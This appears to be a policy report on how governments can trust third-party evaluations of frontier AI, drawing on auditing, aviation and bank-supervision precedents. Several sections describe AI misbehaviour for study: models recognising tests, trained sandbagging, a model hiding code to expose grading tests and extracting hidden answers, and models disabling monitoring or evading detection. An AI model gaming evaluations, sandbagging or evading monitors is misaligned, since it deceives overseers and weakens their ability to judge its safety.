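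Paying for accuracy would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. Two competent chemists should find similar concentrations in the same water, but two competent AI evaluators may get different results from the same model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. Paying evaluators to match a checker's results could therefore penalise one that found a real danger the checker missed. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, but few organisations can test frontier models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where getting to know a client is costly. Longer assignments suit AI better than a new evaluator every year, because evaluators need time to learn how a developer's systems work.

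### Company audits after Enron

American company auditors had much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's pollution auditors. *Making environmental audits honest*, an opinion article by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, cites Enron as a case where auditors were more loyal to the firm than to the public. Enron, a Texan energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its accounts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

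In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from other work for the company. Andersen staff had offices in Enron's building, and several of Enron's finance executives had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen stopped him from working on Enron matters. Andersen employees shredded Enron documents as regulators began to investigate, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

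Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit and requires the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years. A firm must also wait a year before auditing a company whose finance chief came from its own audit team. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, now hires the auditor, though the company still pays for the audit.

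The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to also make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress declined. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform in any industry, including this one, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

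Audits nevertheless seem to have improved where the new board could inspect them. Some foreign governments kept its inspectors out, so in a 2016 study the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux was able to compare foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. He found that auditors open to inspection were more likely than those that were not to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it suggests that the prospect of inspection can improve an auditor's work even when the client still pays the auditor.

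Inspection has not made audits reliable. In 2023 the board found that in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share across all audits may be lower, because the board often selects riskier ones, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay 50 million dollars after senior staff cheated by using leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The leak came partly through people who had moved from the board to KPMG. People in AI evaluation also change employers often, so an inspector of AI evaluators would have to guard its plans against similar leaks.

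The ban on selling other services could easily carry over to AI, and would probably rule out Accenture as Anthropic's evaluator. Inspections of evaluators could carry over too. An overseer with a legal right to METR's working papers could check whether the evidence Anthropic redacted supports METR's conclusions.

AI evaluators lack the settled standards that auditors have. Accounting rules determine whether a debt must appear on a balance sheet, but no comparable rule sets how much testing justifies the claim that a model cannot help build a biological weapon. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found the same gap in a framework for AI regulation that OpenAI proposed. The framework specified in far more detail how federal law would override state law than how to measure risk or who would assess it.

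An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification could become a trusted signal in AI, as audits did for companies, and could give insurers a basis for covering catastrophic risks. That is plausible in the long run, but Enron had a clean audit opinion when it collapsed. If outsiders treat verification as a sign of safety before standards for it exist, they may be relying on a signal as unreliable as Enron's audit.

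### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it. The agency lacks the staff to check every component, so the law allows it to delegate much of the work to engineers employed by the manufacturer. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to the agency. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed them. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were authorized to do this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

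Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Several official investigations then examined how the FAA came to approve the system.

A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA had received information about it in fragments. The reviewers also saw signs that Boeing put undue pressure on engineers acting for the FAA. In 2021 the US transport department's inspector general concluded that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash.

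In September 2020, the transport committee of the House of Representatives reported several occasions on which Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA failed to tell the agency about safety concerns. In a simulator in 2012, for instance, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the authorised employees knew about the test, but the FAA did not learn of it before the crashes. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

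In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transport secretary defended the FAA's delegation system as effective and doubted that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. Its view is easier to accept for routine work, where the agency knows what it is handing over. MCAS was different because the FAA delegated its review without knowing how dangerous MCAS had become. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal to base the depth of testing on risk has the same weakness, because it relies on knowing the risk before the testing is done.

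In December 2020, Congress changed the law to require the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and to bar manufacturers from interfering with their work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had given managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against these employees, but that managers could still do so, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs.

Embedded AI evaluators are better protected in this respect, because the developer does not employ them and so cannot cut their salaries. The lesson from Boeing applies more directly to the developer's own safety staff, who run most tests and know most about what went wrong in them. An outside evaluator who receives only the staff's approved summaries is in roughly the FAA's position with MCAS. Employees therefore need a protected way to tell evaluators about a worrying result, and OpenAI's terms for Apollo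 Research do not give them one.

The FAA's power to withhold a certificate has no equivalent for AI models in the United States. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. The Decoder reports that he proposed a system based on the FAA, in which qualified third parties would test AI models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under the proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

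Such an agency would have less to go on than the FAA. Under aviation guidance, a failure bad enough to destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers have long experience of estimating how often parts fail. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable failure rate for a model that might deceive its developer. The FAA had legal power and a numerical standard when it approved the MAX, but these could not make up for what Boeing had not told it.

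### Bank examiners

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses bank supervision as its precedent for embedded evaluation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Bank examiners do similar checks.

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) explains how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises the largest banks. Supervisors look for unsafe practices and make sure banks correct them, which is a separate job from writing the rules. A team follows a particular bank all year, and its members have traditionally worked in that bank's offices. They read internal reports, question managers, examine particular activities in depth and rate the bank's condition.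 They then tell the bank what to fix and by when.

The law gives these requests force. Examiners can see a bank's books and records, and obstructing an examination is a crime. If a bank does not correct a problem, its regulator can issue binding orders, impose fines or remove executives. A bank can show its regulator confidential legal advice and keep the right to withhold it from everyone else. A similar rule for AI would give developers less reason to keep legally privileged documents from evaluators.

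Despite these powers, the New York Fed did not prevent the largest banks from taking the risks that led to the 2008 crisis. Some of the reasons had little to do with how examiners behaved. The Federal Reserve's oversight of banking groups focused on the safety of the banks within them and relied heavily on other supervisors for the rest. No federal regulator had enough authority over risks to the whole financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Regulatory Reform* set out the extra powers a regulator would need to address those risks.

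Examiners had also failed to use their powers. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, to investigate what had gone wrong, and gave him free access to staff. Common Dreams (2014) describes his report, which found that examiners were afraid to make mistakes or contradict their superiors, and that managers softened findings through consensus and repeated vetting. People Beim interviewed believed that supervisors had shown "excessive deference" to banks and had been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. One employee described seeing capture, in which an overseer drifts towards the interests of those it oversees.

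The deference came partly from how examiners got their information. According to Bloomberg News, the Beim report found that in-house examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, and often thought that avoiding confrontation would help. They had a legal right to the documents, but still needed bankers to explain them and mention what they left out. The report was based on interviews and did not measure how many problems examiners had missed, so it cannot show how much deference contributed to the failure. But the interviewees were describing their own workplace and had little to gain from criticising it.

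The evidence after 2008 is mixed. The Federal Reserve moved major decisions about the largest banks to a committee drawn from across its system, which gave the people closest to a bank less control over its treatment. The New York Fed also hired specialists, including Carmen Segarra, whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, in some of which her superiors pressed her to soften her finding that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed fired her in 2012 but denied that her findings were the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. The recordings are good evidence that examiners could still face pressure to soften a finding after the Beim report, but they cover only one team, so they don't show how common this was.

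In a second case, a JPMorgan trading office lost more than six billion dollars in 2012. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that New York Fed staff had recognised risks in that office and planned examinations of it in 2008 and 2010, but never carried them out. The inspector general attributed this largely to competing priorities and stretched resources. METR's small team at Anthropic could easily have a similar problem.

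Bloomberg News reported that officials considered a plan to counter banks' influence over the examiners in their offices, but it was dropped during Donald Trump's first presidency. The AI policy writer Leicht wants a few people from a third-party organisation to be permanently present in each AI company, reading its Slack messages, looking through its logs and sitting in its cafeteria. He argues that the most serious risks may come from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test. This is a good reason to place people inside the company, but the New York Fed's experience suggests that after years there they may become reluctant to embarrass the staff they see every day.

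Deference is likely to be a greater problem for AI evaluators than it was for bank examiners, because evaluators need a developer's permission to return. Rotating staff between developers would help, though companies' fears about trade secrets make this harder. Having people outside the embedded team review its findings would also help, provided the reviewers cannot quietly remove unwelcome ones.

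Bank supervision also relies on secrecy, which would work badly for AI evaluation. Examiners keep most of their findings confidential, and the Beim report was released only later. Secrecy is defensible when an examiner can order a bank to fix a problem, especially if news of the problem could cause a run on the bank. Most AI evaluators can't order a developer to fix anything, so publication is their main way of getting a problem fixed. They would lose that if a developer held them to the same confidentiality and no regulator had a bank examiner's powers.

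## How much should a regulator believe an evaluation result?

If publication is an AI evaluator's main way of getting a problem fixed, regulators need to know how much to believe what it publishes. Even an independent evaluator can mislead them by accident, especially when it reports that it found no problems.

One working attack proves that a capability exists, whereas a failed attempt may only mean that the test was weak. Adverse findings can also be wrong, especially when they are scores rather than demonstrations. If a model does well on a hacking test because it found the answers online, the score overstates its skill. But most errors in tests for dangerous capabilities make a model look safer than it is.

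### How tests go wrong

Weak elicitation is the most familiar cause of a false negative. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how much poorly chosen prompts can hide. They showed models transcripts and asked questions designed to reveal whether the models could tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them on every model. When Li and colleagues chose questions for each model separately, they found that the fixed set understated this ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The fixed set worked well for GPT-5.4 and worse for other models, and nobody could have known in advance which models it would suit.

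Evaluators can also overdo elicitation. If they adjust their prompts until a model does well on certain questions, the prompts may suit only those questions. In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls reporting results on the questions used for tuning one of the most common elicitation mistakes. It suggests dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent of the total for tuning, and the rest kept unseen until the final run.

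Short testing periods make all of this harder. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind METR's best-known measurement, a model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. METR runs the model about 1,000 times, six times on each task. In theory this takes a day, but it usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious runs. An evaluator with about a week, as outsiders had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, might not finish even this one measurement.

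Rare behaviour is easy to miss. Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring once in every 1,000 long tasks, and an evaluator has time for 300. The evaluator has a 74 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). If customers then give the model a million such tasks, it will try about 1,000 times.

More time would not solve the problem of evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, would pick out the test about 76 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 89 per cent. In each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or act on it.

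Some models notice without prompting that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced this awareness in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent later. Models that do not write out their reasoning voice it less than 1 per cent of the time, but they may still recognise tests. Awareness can distort results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. A regulator would learn more from that refusal than from a favourable assessment that left out the problem.

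Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is hard to detect even when evaluators are looking for it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which another team had trained to underperform in tests. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one model correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Such training is therefore better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it was hiding something, and a regulator mostly needs the measurement. The exercise involved one team of investigators, and the sandbagging models had been trained to deceive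 them, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary models sandbag.

Faulty test questions cause errors that have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, Canada's innovation and industry department, gives the example of a question asking who the current prime minister of Canada is. After an election, an old answer key may mark a correct answer wrong. Errors can also enter after the test is over. In March 2026, METR had to correct a statistical mistake in its time-horizon estimates.

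Questions can be accurate but too easy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of evaluation and AI safety, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks. That analysis found 29 to be highly saturated, meaning that the leading models scored too close together for the benchmark to separate them reliably. The tests in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* had this problem. They measure how long a task a model can manage without writing out its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra scored close to the top of the scale. Its time horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, so a regulator with a 30-minute limit could not have told whether Astra exceeded it.

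Finally, even a good test may have been run on a different model from the one people use. METR's published measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, comes from an early version. The International Network warns that companies that host models sometimes run compressed or misconfigured copies that perform worse than the original. Evaluators can catch some of these problems by comparing a few early results with the developer's own scores, but only if those scores are accurate and come from the version that customers will get.

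### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a model that cheats. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. The model cheated, by METR's definition, if it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

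METR published three estimates from the same set of runs:

| How METR treated cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

A regulator who saw only the lowest figure would probably not be alarmed, because that figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest figure is about 24 times as large and amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. A regulator who saw only that figure might think the model had made a sudden leap and try to stop its release.

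Counting cheating as failure shows what the model achieved within the rules, but it underrates a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success shows how often the model could pass by any means, but it overstates how much real work the model could do. Leaving the cheating out is a compromise, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and it regards all values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

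A regulator concerned about AI agents escaping from tests would care more about the cheating than the time horizon, because this agent looked for weaknesses in its environment and used them. METR thinks its prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so the rate in these tests may not match the rate in ordinary use.

METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The judgement is reasonable, but it relies on the developer's own numbers and assumes that the model follows the trend, which a regulator would want a test to check.

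METR also judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI went further, claiming that the model did not reach even the lower "High" threshold. A model can reach High without reaching Critical, so METR's judgement does not confirm OpenAI's claim, though an official reading quickly could easily think it does.

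METR also found some reassurance in the model's misconduct, in a post that OpenAI had the right to review and approve. OpenAI had detected the cheating and concealment and told METR about them, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice more worrying tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. That possibility is a good reason to distrust a clean record. The reassurance about this model is weaker, because catching a model that misbehaves openly is little evidence that OpenAI would catch one that hides its intentions well. METR accepts that testing before release cannot settle this.

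### How much a clean result should change a regulator's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far a regulator should revise its opinion after a test. In the example below, all the numbers are invented. Suppose that 20 per cent of new models have a certain dangerous capability, and that a test raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the models that lack it. After a clean result, the chance that a model is dangerous is

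P(dangerous | clean) = P(clean | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(clean).

If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a poor test that detects 60 per cent of them passes the other 80, along with 760 of the 800 safe models. A good test detects 95 per cent and passes only 10 dangerous models. In a third case, the evaluator uses the good test, but developers withhold half of all adverse findings and the regulator cannot tell a withheld finding from a clean result.

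| What happens | Dangerous models with no adverse finding published | Safe models with no adverse finding published | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor test, everything published | 80 | 760 | 80 ÷ 840 = 9.5% |
| Good test, everything published | 10 | 760 | 10 ÷ 770 = 1.3% |
| Good test, half of adverse findings withheld | 105 | 780 | 105 ÷ 885 = 11.9% |

In the third case, the good test missed 10 dangerous models and developers withheld the findings on another 95. The regulator would have been better off with the poor test and full publication. Improving the test still helps the developers, who know the results, but no longer helps anyone who sees only what they publish.

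In the example, a clean result from the poor test is weak evidence because the test misses many dangerous models. It flags 60 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones, so the odds that a model is dangerous rise twelvefold when the test finds a danger but fall by a factor of only about 2.4 when it finds nothing. With the good test, the odds rise or fall by a factor of 19, so a clean result is as strong evidence as an adverse one. A regulator therefore has no reason to dismiss every clean result, but it needs some idea of how many real dangers the test would have missed.

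The proficiency tests that Kalkar and colleagues recommend could provide an estimate of the detection rate. Taylor and colleagues ran a similar exercise, but it involved too few models to give a reliable rate. They warn that models trained to hide a capability may reveal it more easily than models that deliberately underperform without being trained to.

A second evaluator is more useful if it uses a different method from the first. If two evaluators ran the poor test and their errors were unrelated, a second clean result would lower the chance of danger from 9.5 to about 4.2 per cent. If both used the same prompts and made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 9.5 per cent.

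A regulator could also learn more from missing results if it knew which tests had taken place. If developers always published clean results from the good test but withheld half of the adverse ones, 95 of the 115 models with missing results would be dangerous, or about 83 per cent. Developers would then gain little by withholding a finding. The International Network considers it good practice for evaluators to settle their methods and objectives before they collect any data. If evaluators also registered each test with the regulator at that point, the regulator could treat a missing result as a warning.

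### What a report must contain

A regulator can make these adjustments only if evaluators explain how they reached their results. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined what evaluators usually disclose. They drew up a template from 25 earlier papers on evaluation and refined it through interviews with 10 people who design, run, write up or study evaluations. They then scored 20 reports on advanced models published between 2023 and early 2025, and checked 21 laws, standards and company policies for guidance on reporting.

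An audit card is a structured summary that accompanies a result. It covers six subjects:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they tested, and for what purpose
- how they tested it and how to read the scores
- what access, computing power, time and money they had
- how they were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

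Throughout, evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits.

Staufer and colleagues scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on each part of the template. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' resources, and only 3 gave any details of how the organisation chose its evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Even those 3 mostly described the people hired for comparison with the model rather than the evaluators. No report stated what change to the model would make its results out of date.

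The study measured disclosure and did not judge whether the evaluations were good. A report could get full marks on outside review by disclosing that it had none and explaining why. The scores are also coarse and now fairly old. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol covers much of what the earlier reports left out, including the access METR received, its confidence intervals and OpenAI's right to block METR from publishing some conclusions.

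The laws and policies gave evaluators little reason to do better. Only 8 of the 21 called for information about selection, payment or conflicts of interest, and 2 called for information about access and resources. The interviews also suggest that evaluators write mainly for other technical people. Policymakers have little time and often read reports only for the main points, so they may never see a limitation that appears only in an appendix. The most important limitations should be in the summary, next to the results they qualify.

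Canada's institute, in advice that ISED published, proposes a shorter list of what evaluators should report at a minimum: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. In its example of uncertainty, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 74 to 89 per cent. A second model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were asked. A regulator could not tell from it whether the evaluator had used the wrong prompts or tested the wrong version.

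The Canadian institute wants transparency by default but would withhold dangerous technical details, methods for bypassing safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. It distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it. A regulator should be treated as a trusted body. A regulator that receives only the public version has to rely on the evaluator's judgement about the evidence it cannot see.

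France's institute starts from the decision a test is meant to inform. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that it advises evaluators to ask who will use the work and which results would change what they do next. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, if METR and a regulator had agreed beforehand how to treat cheating for a particular decision, nobody could later have chosen whichever of the three estimates suited them.

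The International Network's guidance is more detailed than the Canadian advice but covers less. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs with the model version and settings, report uncertainty, and search transcripts for cheating and signs of evaluation awareness. But it covers only automated tests, in which software or another model marks the answers, and doesn't explain how to interpret the results. It also excludes tests of safeguards, of a model's own tendencies, and of how much a model helps a human attacker. Regulators worried about severe harm need those tests most, so for now they will have to rely on other guidance or write their own.

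A report also needs to show how its evidence supports its conclusion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. This finding did not mean that the risk was high. A regulator that received the review could have asked Anthropic for the missing evidence before deciding whether to accept the claim.

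### Is evaluation ready to support binding rules?

The errors described above partly support the view that evaluation is too immature for binding rules. Staufer and colleagues call the science of evaluating AI nascent. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also found no broad safety protocol that evaluators applied consistently to the leading models. Organisations assume different attackers, allow different numbers of attempts and mark answers differently, so their results are hard to compare.

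A law based on such results could be arbitrary. If it had banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been legal under METR's usual scoring and illegal under the other two methods. A company could lose a product because of a choice of scoring method that experts had not agreed on. Writing a test into law would also give developers a strong reason to train their models to pass it, and the law might still require the test long after the test had stopped separating safe models from dangerous ones.

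Regulators already act on uncertain evidence when they know its limits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that delaying a model does society 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 20. If a delay would prevent the larger harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5 per cent. A clean result from the poor test leaves that chance at 9.5 per cent, so the regulator should wait and ask for a better test. A clean result from the good test lowers it to 1.3 per cent, so the model can go ahead. The regulator doesn't need precise figures, because it would make the same decision if the 9.5 per cent were really 6 or 15.

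The example makes the decision look easier than it is, because nobody knows the true share of dangerous models or how many dangers a given test misses. Developers and regulators would also disagree about the costs. But a regulator that waits for better science is still deciding on the same poor evidence, and in practice it accepts the developer's judgement about whether to release the model. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that even flawed benchmark scores remain useful evidence if readers take the flaws into account.

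The argument that evaluation science is immature is strongest against rules that attach an automatic penalty to a score. It is much weaker against rules that require developers to allow testing, keep records and disclose results, or that let a regulator order a second test after a worrying result. The standard in the safety chapter of the EU's code, for example, is that developers show their evaluations are sound, apply to real conditions and can be reproduced. They can meet it with better tests as the science improves.

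The reply depends on evaluators stating the limits of their evidence, and most of the reports Staufer and colleagues reviewed left out several of the limits that matter most. A duty to report these limits is therefore the easiest binding rule to justify now. Regulators would need the information before they could safely attach heavier consequences to a result, and the case for the duty does not depend on any particular test being accurate.

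## Can governments rely on voluntary testing agreements?

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States test unreleased models almost entirely without binding rules, relying on developers to agree to give them access. For a long time, the main worry was that a company might change its mind. But in September 2026, AISI did not get to test an important model, apparently because of pressure from the American government.

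### How the institutes gained access

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the international summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* defines its mission as minimising surprise to Britain and humanity from sudden advances in AI. The Biden administration founded an American counterpart the same month. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not police AI companies.

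Both institutes hired from the field they were going to test. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became AISI's research director. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the organisation that METR grew out of, became head of AI safety at the American institute. These hires knew how to test frontier models and what to ask their developers, but they also had the social and career ties that worry critics of private evaluators.

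People also move from government to the developers. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic. According to her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), he planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. She called this a clear conflict of interest.

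Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let AISI test their latest models before release. Six months later, *Safety first?* (2024), a critique by the London-based Ada Lovelace Institute, cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access AISI requested. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs then asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access. When developers did grant access, AISI could usually send prompts to the model but not see its training data.

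Access improved later that year. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024 that let it test new models before and after release. In November the two institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that AISI had evaluated 16 models by March 2025.

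Voluntary testing agreements give a testing institute a chance to find a problem early, but no means of making the developer act on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the agreements also do not guarantee that the version tested is the one customers will use.

Developers can also control what the American institute learns from tests by others. In February 2025 the institute authorised Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers, as its first outside evaluator. FedScoop reports that developers tested by Scale AI could choose whether to share their results with the institute. Developers had a reason to withhold bad results, which would give officials too favourable a picture of the models tested.

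### New names and mandates

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its interest in loss of control. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that safety standards would no longer limit innovators. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and lead unclassified tests for capabilities that might threaten national security, particularly in hacking and biological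 and chemical weapons. It was also to look for hidden behaviour in foreign models and resist what the administration considered excessive regulation abroad.

CAISI therefore kept the job of testing models but also took on promoting the companies that make them, and these two jobs can conflict. If CAISI found a serious flaw in an American model just before a Chinese rival came out, publishing the finding would help security but hurt competitiveness, and CAISI's list of tasks doesn't specify which should come first.

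In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the order gave the new term the same legal definition as the old one. CAISI has since been renamed CAISSI, presumably because of the order. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, which is almost the same role as in 2025.

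### Where American authority lies

CAISI has little money for this role. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its budget at about 10 million dollars a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. NIST also says CAISI's role is to "facilitate" testing, which suggests arranging tests with willing companies rather than having the power to demand them.

A June 2026 executive order dealt with AI and security more broadly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a way to strengthen the cyber defences of military and civilian government systems. The order also created a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). These measures give officials more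 reason to want early access to models that are good at hacking.

Other parts of the American government have much stronger powers than CAISI. On 12 June the Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees there, and those abroad. Hendrix (2026), in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, reports that Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer.

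A developer that considers refusing a CAISI test knows that another office in the same department can act against its models. American testing is therefore less voluntary than the agreements suggest, but the pressure depends on what officials want at the time. A developer cannot look up how dangerous a model must be before the department acts, and the public cannot check whether officials treat companies alike.

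Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other advocacy groups in September in asking the Senate for mandatory independent audits and enforceable government standards. The groups wrote that voluntary transparency goes only as far as technology companies allow. In October the White House created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days, until early 2027, to recommend a federal response, including on how companies report breaches. Congress and the White House may therefore still change what CAISI can do.

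### How AISI lost access and regained it

In June, AISI's position still looked strong. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

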